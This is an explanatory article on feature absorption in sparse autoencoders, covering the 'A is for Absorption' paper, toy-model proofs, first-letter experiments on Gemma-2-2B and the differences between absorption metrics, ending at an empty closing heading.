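# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders: the paper "A is for Absorption" and the responses to it

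## Sparse autoencoders and the origins of the paper

Feature absorption is a fault in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the networks that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person can read. A part that seems to stand for a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", does not activate on some words that fit the concept, because a more specific part carries the information instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described and named the fault in *A is for Absorption*, after measuring how well SAEs pick out the first letter of a word. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside neural networks. It bears on the field's hope that people could catch bias or deception in a model by watching the right part of an SAE.

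### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, the small open Google model at the centre of the paper, this vector has 2,304 entries. The obvious way to interpret a network is to study one unit, or neuron, at a time by collecting the text on which its value is high and looking for what the passages have in common. Often they have little in common because the neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

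The usual explanation starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space rather than as the value of one neuron. A concept represented this way is called a feature. The activation for the token "short" would then be a sum of some amount of a "starts with S" direction, some amount of an "adjective" direction, and so on. There also seem to be far more features than dimensions. A space of 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored this way interfere with one another slightly, but the model can tolerate the interference because any one token involves only a few features. As a result, each neuron takes part in many features, which makes individual neurons hard to interpret.

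### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, without labels, in order to pull these overlapping directions apart. Its hidden units are called latents. The word "feature" stays reserved for the concept in the model, which a latent may or may not match. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a list $f$ with one number per latent, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat{a}$:

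$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ is a direction that one latent detects. The encoder measures how far the activation points in that direction, adds a bias from $b_{enc}$, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative results with zero and so leaves most latents inactive. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, scaled by how strongly the latent fires. A latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ, and in absorption they do.

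Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty (an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' absolute values), and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE should trade for sparsity. Without the penalty, a network with more latents than dimensions could copy activations perfectly in many ways, nearly all of them uninterpretable. The penalty is based on the hypothesis that if only a few features are present in each token, the shortest accurate description of an activation should be a list of those features.

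Researchers want an interpretable decomposition, but the loss measures only sparsity and reconstruction. The team's summary post, also called *A is for Absorption*, attributes the unreliability of latents partly to this gap.

Researchers have built several variants of the SAE. In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent fires only when its input passes a learned threshold. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest latents for each token. All of these designs train the SAE to describe each activation with few latents.

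Two numbers describe the resulting SAE, L0 and width. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, and the designer lowers it by raising $\lambda$ or, in a TopK SAE, by choosing a smaller *k*. A lower L0 gives a shorter but usually less accurate description of each token. Width is the total number of latents. The SAEs in the paper's main experiments have widths of about 16,000 and 65,000, roughly seven and twenty-eight times the dimension of the activations, and the wider ones have room for more specialised latents.

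### How a latent gets its name, and what the name can hide

Training produces thousands of latents, identified only by index numbers. To find out what latent 6510 does, a researcher typically opens its dashboard, a page showing the passages on which it fires most strongly. If the highlighted words in the top passages all begin with S, the researcher calls it the "starts with S" latent. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, lets users search more than 50 million latents and similar vectors.

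This procedure is much better at exposing false firings than missed cases. If the latent fires strongly on a word that does not begin with S, the word appears on the dashboard. But a word that begins with S never appears if the latent stays silent on it, so finding these misses requires checking the latent against a labeled list of S-words. Chanin and colleagues point out that most earlier work relied on top-activating examples, and that some more rigorous studies checked only whether a latent was right when it fired. The little work on missed cases had found more of them than expected, without explaining why.

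The standard measures for the two kinds of error are precision and recall. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct. Recall is the share of all the true cases on which it fires. Suppose a test set contains 100 tokens that start with S, and a latent fires on 50 tokens, 45 of which start with S. Its precision is 45/50, or 0.90, and its recall is 45/100, or 0.45. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean,

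$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 0.60 here, closer to the worse number than a plain average would be. Someone reading this latent's dashboard would see a detector that is right nine times in ten, and would have no hint of the 55 words it missed.

Low recall alone does not show that the SAE is at fault, because the model might not represent the first letter of those 55 words. To check this, the team used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier, in this case a logistic regression, trained on labelled activations to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. The team trained its probes on 80% of the tokens and scored both probes and latents on the other 20%. If the probe identifies a word as an S-word but the latent does not, the activations contained the information and the latent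 missed it. A probe also yields a direction, so researchers can measure how closely a latent aligns with it.

A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information. To test this, the team used ablation, which means setting a latent to zero and measuring how the model's output changes. They first inserted the SAE into the model's computation and added back whatever it failed to reconstruct, so that inserting it did not itself change the output. Then they set one latent to zero, recomputed the output, restored the latent and repeated the process for the next one. If the model's confidence in the right answer dropped by a large amount, the answer depended on that latent.

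### Feature splitting

SAE researchers already knew that an SAE's width affects what its latents represent. In feature splitting, a general latent in a narrow SAE becomes several more specific latents in a wider one, so "math" might be replaced by "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues credit the first description to Trenton Bricken and co-workers in 2023, and they found a clear example of their own with the letter L. In one SAE on the first layer of Gemma-2-2B (layer 0, width 16,000, L0 of 105), two latents align with the probe for "starts with L". Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that begin with a capital, in passages containing "LC", "LIFT" or "Louise". Because both latents are in the same SAE, the example shows the result of a split but not the change from a narrower SAE to a wider one.

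The team detected splits with a k-sparse probe, a linear probe that may use only *k* latents. If adding a second latent makes the probe much better, the concept is probably split between the two. For the letter L, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each latent after that added less than 0.01. For N, each extra latent added less than 0.01, so one latent did about as well as a small group. The team counted a split whenever F1 rose by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose by inspection, though any value between 0.01 and 0.05 separated the cases well. By this measure, splitting is more common in SAEs with a low L0.

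Splitting of this sort does little harm. A researcher can find words that start with L by taking the tokens on which either latent fires, and can now also tell capitalized words from lowercase ones. The summary post treats the two versions as equally valid decompositions of one concept. A researcher who found only latent 7657 would miss every lowercase word, but could state the rule behind that gap and look for the other latent. In absorption, the general latent misses scattered words that follow no rule a person would guess from its dashboard.

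### Why first letters

Measuring a latent's recall requires knowing every case in which it should fire. For most interesting concepts, nobody knows this; there is no complete list of deceptive sentences, for example. First letters are an exception, because a few lines of code can label every token in the vocabulary without judgement calls. The team used only tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space, which gave them 26 concepts and a correct answer for each token.

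The task is harder for a language model than it looks, because the model receives tokens as whole units, without their individual letters. It has to learn about spelling in training, and earlier research had shown that models do. In 2022, Ayush Kaushal and Kyle Mahowald used small neural networks as probes to recover letters from the token embeddings of an older model, GPT-J. In 2023, Matthew Watkins and Joseph Bloom found that linear probes did about as well.

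Chanin and colleagues then checked that Gemma-2-2B can use the first-letter information it encodes. They gave it a prompt with ten solved examples, in the form "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to give. The model identified first letters accurately for both short and long tokens, but it spelled out whole tokens less accurately as they got longer. The first-letter answer is also a single token, which makes the effect of an ablation easy to interpret.

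Spelling is a convenient test case, but a commenter under the summary post suggested early on that it may be too unusual a task for the results to generalize much to other things language models do. The person who replied proposed testing parts of speech next, with a general "noun" latent and specific ones for words like "dogs" and "cats", and conceded that the prediction still needed an experiment.

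### From a summer project to a NeurIPS oral

The paper came out of the 2024 round of LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research), a full-time programme in which supervised teams of three or four are expected to produce an academic-style paper. David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka and Hardik Bhatnagar contributed equally, and Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised. The preprint lists LASR Labs as an affiliation for all five, along with University College London for Chanin and Decode Research for Bloom. Bloom has since become Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Joseph Bloom*, a profile by MATS, another research training programme.

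The project used two tools supported by Decode Research, SAELens and Neuronpedia. Bloom wrote SAELens, a library for training SAEs on language models, and Chanin is also credited on it. Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia, which began with a game in which users wrote explanations of neurons. In early 2024, Bloom directed the site's shift from the game to serving interpretability researchers. The team used its dashboards to inspect latents such as 7112 and 7657. The SAEs came from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, which covers every layer of Gemma-2-2B at several levels of sparsity. With these existing SAEs, a small team could test more than 200 without training any.

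"A is for Absorption" appeared as a preprint in September 2024. It acknowledged that its evidence came from only one language model and one SAE design, JumpReLU. It called absorption "likely a logical consequence" of the sparsity loss and said it should be possible to reproduce the effect in a toy model, which had not yet been built.

Two shorter versions appeared at workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, in December 2024. In the version presented at the Interpretable AI Workshop on 15 December, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) attributed the problem more firmly to promoting sparsity when features occur together. The other, titled *A is for Absorption* with a subtitle ending in "Spelling Tasks", focused more on the open question of how to judge an SAE's quality and offered first letters as a case study.

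Theoretical support came over the following months. A group from the winter 2024–25 cohort of the MATS programme published *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction (ft. absorption)*, a proof sketch showing that the pressure for sparsity leads to absorption in a simplified SAE. The full revision of the paper, with Satvik Golechha as a sixth author, contains a proof for a similarly simplified SAE and the toy models that the preprint had only proposed. It also partly addresses the complaint about the narrow evidence base. The team used SAELens to train their own SAEs on two more language models, using the ordinary L1 penalty on Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK designs on Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption there too. The revised abstract states that optimising for sparsity causes absorption whenever the underlying features form a hierarchy, a claim the preprint had qualified with "likely".

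NeurIPS accepted this version for its 2025 main conference and selected it for an oral presentation, which only a small share of papers receive. The programme lists it, under all six authors' names, as the first talk in the session *Oral 4A Language Model 2* on the afternoon of 4 December 2025.

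## What feature absorption is and why sparsity produces it

Feature absorption arises between a parent and a child feature, where the parent is present whenever the child is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "short", because every "short" token starts with S but most tokens that start with S are not "short". An SAE with absorption has a latent that seems to track the parent but doesn't fire on some tokens where the parent is present. A more specific latent fires on those tokens instead, and its decoder adds the parent's direction along with the child's. Absorption differs from ordinary low recall because information about the parent still reaches the reconstruction through this unexpected latent.

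### What each latent reads and writes

Chanin and colleagues illustrate the fault by comparing an ideal pair of latents with an absorbed pair:

| Solution | Latent | Encoder fires on | Decoder writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | "starts with S" | every token that starts with S | "starts with S" |
| Ideal | "short" | "short" | "short" |
| Absorbed | "starts with S" | tokens that start with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
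| Absorbed | "short" | "short" | "short" + "starts with S" |

Both solutions reconstruct the activation for "short" exactly, but the ideal one uses two active latents and the absorbed one uses only one, so a loss that rewards sparsity favours absorption. In the absorbed solution, the general latent still writes the right direction, and the specific latent still fires on the right tokens. The errors are in the general latent's encoder and the specific latent's decoder.

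When feature splitting produces separate lowercase and uppercase "starts with L" latents, both still represent only the letter L. In absorption, a latent for "short" mainly represents the word, and the first letter is only part of its output. To collect all the S-words, a researcher would have to find every word-specific latent that includes some of the "starts with S" direction.

### A toy model with known features

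A language model's true features are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial activations built from features they chose. They used four orthogonal feature directions of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each, always at a strength of 1.0. Each input was the sum of the directions present. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million inputs, using an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, with each latent's encoder and decoder pointing along one true feature.

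Next, the team made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. The latent for feature 0 kept a perfect decoder direction but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 fired on the right inputs, but its decoder wrote the sum of features 0 and 1. Features 2 and 3 stayed independent and kept clean latents. This SAE had a latent available for every feature, and the feature directions did not overlap. Absorption can therefore occur without superposition (packing more features into a space than it has dimensions) or a shortage of latents.

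### Why absorption lowers the loss

The revised paper's proof uses a similar pair of features. Let $f_1$ be the parent's direction and $f_2$ the child's, both of length 1 and at right angles. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs that differ only in a number $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
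| Child's | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

If an input contains only the parent, the parent's latent fires at 1, the child's latent stays at 0, and the decoder returns $f_1$. If the input contains both features, the child's latent fires at 1 and the parent's latent fires at

$$(f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta.$$

The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2,$$

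which is exact for every value of $\delta$. The child's latent supplies precisely the amount of $f_1$ that the parent's latent no longer does.

The sparsity cost, however, changes with $\delta$. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent is present alone. The activations add up to $2-\delta$ in the first case and 1 in the second, so the average cost is

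$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

In the toy model, $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20, so the sparsity loss falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so even a very small sparsity penalty favours absorption within this family.

For many SAEs this calculation overstates the saving. At $\delta = 1$ the child's decoder vector is $f_1 + f_2$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, and a longer decoder vector lets a latent produce the same output from a smaller activation. Researchers often close this loophole by fixing every decoder vector at length 1, as in the earlier toy-model study *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Under that constraint the child's latent must fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the cost becomes

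$$p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}.$$

This still falls until $\delta = 1$, but only to about 0.27. Two latents reach $f_1+f_2$ in two steps at right angles, for a sparsity penalty of 2, while one latent reaches it along the diagonal, for a penalty of about 1.41. In an early run of the toy model, the child's latent fired at 1.42 when both features were present, almost exactly the length of the diagonal.

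The proof compares solutions within only one family, so it does not establish that full absorption is the best solution overall or that training will find it. It also assumes that features are at right angles to each other, that each feature has a fixed strength, and that the child feature never occurs without its parent.

A later result removes the restriction to one family. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asked which sets of latents can be a local minimum of the loss, meaning that no small change would lower it. Dorrell kept the L1 penalty and unit-length decoder vectors but allowed the features to lie at any angle. For two latents, the condition concerns what one of them does while the other is off. Let $z$ be the child latent's activation, $\bar z$ its average, and $\theta$ the angle between the two decoder vectors. Over the inputs on which the parent's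 latent is off, the value $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the smallest and largest values of

$$\frac{z - \bar z}{\bar z}.$$

In a strict hierarchy, the child's latent is always off when the parent's is off, so $z$ is 0 and the expression can only equal $-1$. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents point in the same direction and are effectively one latent. Separate parent and child latents that both fire whenever they should are therefore never a stable solution.

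Absorption restores stability because the latents for "parent without this child" and "child" never fire together. Dorrell therefore describes absorption as a kind of feature splitting in which one category is "none of the others".

Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 of its latents broke it on the kind of text used in training. Some pairs did break it on French or German Wikipedia and on code, and these tended to be hierarchical. The result on familiar text is encouraging for the theory, but the condition is necessary but not sufficient. And Dorrell derived it for an ideal encoder that finds the best possible activations for every input, whereas a standard SAE uses only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU.

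### How the general latent stays silent

A linear probe can find the "starts with S" direction in the activation for "snake", so Joseph Miller asked Bloom how a "starts with S" latent that reads this direction could avoid firing on that word. Bloom was unsure at the time, but guessed that a linear detector can compute something like "starts with S and is not snake", and that an SAE can use such a detector without spoiling its output because its encoder and decoder have separate weights.

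The toy model and the proof support both guesses. The general latent's own encoder contains the "snake" direction with a negative sign, so the latent can stay off on "snake" without any signal from the "snake" latent. When the word is "snake", the positive contribution from "starts with S" and the negative contribution from "snake" cancel, and the general latent outputs zero. On other S-words the negative contribution is absent, so the latent fires normally.

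This solution works only if the encoder and decoder have separate weights. If the decoder used the same vector as the encoder, a latent that detected $f_1 - f_2$ would also write $f_1 - f_2$, and the reconstruction of every ordinary S-word would contain a negative amount of "snake".

One remedy is to tie the weights, so that the encoder and decoder share the same vectors. In the four-feature toy model, this eliminated absorption, and the SAE recovered the true features. Tying also worked with ten features in nine dimensions, where every pair overlapped slightly, but the SAE could no longer reconstruct its inputs perfectly.

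In *Broken Latents*, Chanin and Till (2024) report that the remedy did not fully work on a real model, since tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed absorption or something like it. They returned to toy models to find out why and identified the number of latents as the deciding factor. In one experiment they gave a tied SAE five latents for 20 features and made two of the features it represented children of a third. The latents for the two children each took on part of the parent's direction, plus a negative amount of the other child's. This mixing resembles what later work calls feature hedging more than absorption in the strict sense, but it also leaves latents that do not match single features. Chanin and Till consider it unlikely that anyone could train an SAE with more latents than a language model has features, so SAEs trained on real models probably have too few latents to avoid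 the problem.

Tying did help when there were more latents than features. Given eight latents for four independent features, a tied SAE recovered the four and left the other latents unused. An ordinary SAE used a spare latent for the combination of two features, and when both occurred, it fired that latent in place of the two separate ones. This kind of fault can therefore occur without a hierarchy. But a hierarchy makes merging worthwhile even when there are no spare latents, because the child feature never appears without its parent, so the child's latent can always represent the combination.

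### Looser hierarchies and SAEs without an L1 penalty

Real features presumably vary in strength, and a child's latent that writes a fixed mixture of two directions cannot adjust one without the other. Chanin and colleagues tested this by letting the parent's strength vary in the toy model. The result was partial absorption, in which the parent's latent fires weakly instead of falling silent:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent's activation | Child latent's activation |
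|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

We can infer from these numbers that the child's latent always adds about 0.78 of the parent's direction. When the parent is stronger than that, the parent's latent supplies the remaining 0.22 or 0.12. When the parent's strength is 0.75, nothing remains to be supplied, so the parent's latent switches off. A weak activation of the parent's latent therefore corrects the child's latent and is a poor guide to how strongly the parent is present.

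The team also relaxed the hierarchy, so that the child occurred with its parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. Absorption became weaker but did not disappear. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.67 when the child was also present. Absorption now makes reconstruction worse when the child is alone, because the child's latent adds some of the absent parent feature to the output. The degree of absorption depends on how heavily the loss weighs sparsity against this error. In an earlier version of this experiment, raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 stopped the parent's latent from firing whenever both features were present.

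Removing the L1 penalty does not remove the incentive either. A BatchTopK SAE works like a TopK SAE but keeps the strongest activations across a batch, an average of $k$ per input. The team trained one with $k = 2$ on 12 features at right angles to each other. The parent was present in 40% of inputs, the child in 60% of those, and each of the other ten features independently in 15% of inputs. The trained SAE showed clear absorption between the parent and the child.

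This happens because the budget of two latents is slightly too small to represent the 2.14 features in an average input separately. If the child's latent also covers the parent, the average input needs only 1.90 latents, which fits the budget. Absorption here improves reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity, rather than improving sparsity at a fixed reconstruction quality as it does under an L1 penalty.

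### Whether training finds the absorbed solution

These arguments concern which solutions have a low loss, but training may stop somewhere else. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show that hierarchies among concepts produce absorption patterns at partial minima. These are points where no change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone lowers the loss, so training can get stuck there. Better optimisation could cure absorption if that were the whole explanation, but it would only produce absorption more reliably if absorption itself lowers the loss. Their analysis uses an approximate loss that counts only inputs with a single feature present, so it does not cover the toy model's central case, in which the parent's and child's directions add together. For that case, the proof by Chanin and colleagues is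 the better guide.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a setting in which training reached neither the true features nor the absorbed solution. For two nested features, the theoretical optimum has one decoder vector along the parent and one along the normalised sum of parent and child, as in full absorption with unit-length vectors. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on 256 features packed into 64 dimensions, varying the share of features in parent–child pairs. None of them learned a merged parent–child vector, and neither did any of another 3,300 SAEs trained with a faster procedure.

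None of these SAEs recovered the full set of features either, even when no features were nested. They reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but few of their latents matched a true feature, and the first 200 latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that training reaches the theoretical optimum. It is much weaker evidence against absorption in practical SAEs, because many of their latents do align with recognisable concepts such as first letters.

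### HiPACE and a different meaning of "absorption"

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive an exact threshold for when a shared code gives a lower loss than separate ones. Their example is a family of concepts such as "fruit", with the children "apple", "banana" and "pear". Each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the direction the family shares, $r_i$ is specific to that child, and $\alpha$ scales $r_i$. The loss adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for every active latent, however strongly it fires.

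Suppose that $k$ children are present at once. An SAE with one latent per child reconstructs the input perfectly at a cost of $\lambda k$. An SAE with only a "fruit" latent pays $\lambda$ once but loses everything specific to the children, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.50 for two children and 0.33 for four. For one child there is no threshold, because the "fruit" latent would lose information without saving anything.

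Zhang and colleagues call the switch to the single latent "parent absorption", but it is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues described. In Zhang's case, the general latent replaces the specific ones, and the reconstruction becomes less accurate. In the first-letter case, the specific latent survives and takes over part of the general latent's work, and the reconstruction can remain just as accurate. The child latents in the *HiPACE* model look like the absorbing "short" latent, since they write the shared direction together with their own. The formula also needs at least two children at once, whereas a token is only one word. *HiPACE* acknowledges in an appendix that the theorem does not predict absorption in Chanin's sense.

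The evidence for the threshold is mixed. In simulations that compared the two codes directly, the switch came within about 5% of the predicted point in all 30 settings, though this mostly confirms the algebra. TopK SAEs trained on the same kind of data came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. For a real model, Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction that a family's estimated threshold would correlate with their measure of absorption at −0.6 or below, but the correlation was +0.41. They attribute much of the failure to the measure, which family size distorts.

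They also designed a second measure, which compares how closely decoder directions match the parent and the children. On held-out families, it correlated with the estimated threshold at −0.605 in one layer and −0.914 in another. These correlations support a link between the theory and how an SAE represents a family of words, but the measure does not test whether a general latent fails to activate on some of the words it should detect.

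## The first-letter experiments and how absorption is measured

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model by checking whether the right first-letter latents fired on each word. They then used ablation to find the latent that the model's answer depended on.

### Reading first letters from activations

The team used the same kind of prompt as in the spelling check, with solved examples followed by a new word such as "dog". They took the activation at the token "dog", not at the end of the line, where the model answers. At "dog", the model has not yet processed the rest of the line, but the solved examples have already made the task clear.

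The probes and the Gemma Scope SAEs received the same activations from Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The team also trained its own SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each SAE and covering only the first eight layers of each model.

For each letter, the team picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Usually one or two latents had a much higher similarity than the rest, and choosing the best single latent with a sparse probe gave nearly identical results.

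No SAE performed as well as the probe. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall. The average F1 score peaked at an L0 of about 25–50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50–100 in the later layers. But the best L0 varied by letter. A rare letter like Z did best at the lowest L0, and others did best at around 30–50. Chanin and colleagues therefore warn against inferring an optimal L0 from the averages.

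### The missing "short"

The clearest case comes from a layer 3 SAE with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent and has an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt with several S-words, it fires on all of them except "short". The probe classifies "short" as an S-word and the model can spell it, so the information is present. Latent 1085 fires instead, and its dashboard shows variants of "short", such as "SHORT".

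Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction. Its contribution could seem negligible from the cosine similarity alone.

The team then ablated the latents active on "short", one at a time. They measured the effect on the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens. If $g[l]$ is the logit for letter $l$ and $y$ is the correct letter, the measure is

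$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l],$$

the correct letter's lead over the average wrong letter. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this lead by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

That effect could also have another cause. Latent 1085 presumably also writes information about the meaning of "short", which the model might need to answer. To test this, the team repeated the ablation but kept the latent's "starts with S" component, the part of its output along the probe direction, and deleted everything else it writes. This ablation no longer had a large effect.

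The two ablations show that the model uses the "starts with S" component to give the first letter of "short", and that the SAE assigns this component to latent 1085. They do not show that Gemma-2-2B stores this letter in an unusual place, because latent 1085 is part of the SAE and the probe finds the letter along the same direction in "short" as in other S-words. The ablations also cannot explain why the SAE assigns the component this way. The evidence for that comes from the toy models and the proof.

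The team also tried to change the model's answer by setting the correct letter's latent to zero and the latent for a random new letter to its average activation on words starting with that letter. With the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since zeroing a latent that is already inactive removes nothing, but the experiment did not test whether the unaffected tokens were the absorbed ones.

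### The original absorption rate

To count such cases across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" investigation into a procedure, which they ran separately for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents with the k-sparse probes and the 0.03 threshold used to detect feature splitting, so that ordinary splits do not count as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, draw a random sample of 200.
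3. Estimate how much ablating each latent would change $m$ on those tokens. The team used integrated gradients, an approximation that is faster than ablating every latent separately.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent whose ablation hurts the answer most has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S-words, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those pass the last step. The absorption rate is then 6%, although the main latents miss 15%. The other 90 misses might have another cause, or might be absorption in a form that the procedure excludes.

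The team chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. Most absorbing latents had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, well above the cutoff, and the team expected any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 to work about as well as 1.0. They also compared the correct letter with the strongest wrong letter instead of the average of the wrong letters, and the rates were only slightly higher.

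Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE the team tested. The rate rose as L0 fell and as width grew. This fits the theory, because saving an active latent is more valuable when fewer can be active, and a wider SAE has more room for word-specific latents. The rate showed no obvious pattern across layers, and the letters most affected differed widely between SAEs.

The procedure works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model's attention copies the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, even if the latent is still absorbing the letter, so an absorption rate of zero in those layers would not show that absorption is absent.

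Chanin and colleagues say the measure probably underestimates absorption. It requires that the main latents not activate at all, so it excludes partial absorption. It also requires one dominant latent, so it misses cases in which several latents absorb the feature together.

### SAEBench's revised score

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, introduced a score that addresses both omissions and works at every layer. Chanin, who helped create the first measure, is a co-author of *SAEBench* and implemented its absorption test with Demian Till. An appendix to the absorption paper outlines the same changes. The revised score is therefore not an independent check on the first measure.

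The main change is to replace ablation with projection. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If latent $i$ has activation $a_i$ and unit-length decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, it contributes $a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}$ along the probe's direction. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents, and $A$ the total contribution of the other latents that count as absorbing. When the main latents supply less than the full projection of the model's activation, the score for that token is

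$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A+M}.$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The final score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The table below uses invented tokens to show how far the two measures can diverge. For each token, the model's activation has a projection of 10 on the probe direction. For the original measure, we assume that a latent's ablation effect is proportional to its contribution.

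| Main latent supplies | Other latents supply | SAEBench score | Original measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 9, from one latent | 1.00 | 1, if its effect leads by at least 1.0 |
| 0 | 9, spread evenly over nine latents | 1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | +3 from some and −3 from others | 0.33 | 0 |

The score in the last row arises because only positive contributions count towards $A$. The other latents' contributions sum to zero, but the score is the same as if they had supplied a third of the letter information.

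SAEBench has settings that could exclude weak or irrelevant contributions, but their default values do not. The minimum share that the absorbing latents must supply is 0, their maximum number is the width of the SAE, and their minimum cosine similarity with the probe is −1, which every vector satisfies. Any latent outside the main group therefore counts if its contribution is positive. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.02, and it is positive half the time. A strongly active latent unrelated to spelling can thus add to the score.

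Rates from the two measures therefore cannot be compared. The original rate is a share of tokens, while the SAEBench score is an average of fractions. A SAEBench score of 0.10 could mean that a tenth of the tokens are fully absorbed, so the main latents miss them, or that the main latents fire on every token but supply only 90% of the letter's direction. Chanin and colleagues prefer the stricter definition for judging whether an SAE works as a classifier.

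Later papers often use a third metric, the full absorption rate. As *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes it, a token counts toward this rate if the main latents are inactive and a single other latent, aligned with the probe, dominates. This is close to the original definition, but it still uses projection instead of ablation. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports both the average and the full rate, and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

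The direction of the scale also varies between papers. Karvonen and colleagues publish one minus the score, so higher is better. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) also treats higher scores as better. In *AdaptiveK*, a value near 0 means little absorption, so lower is better.

### What a low or high rate means

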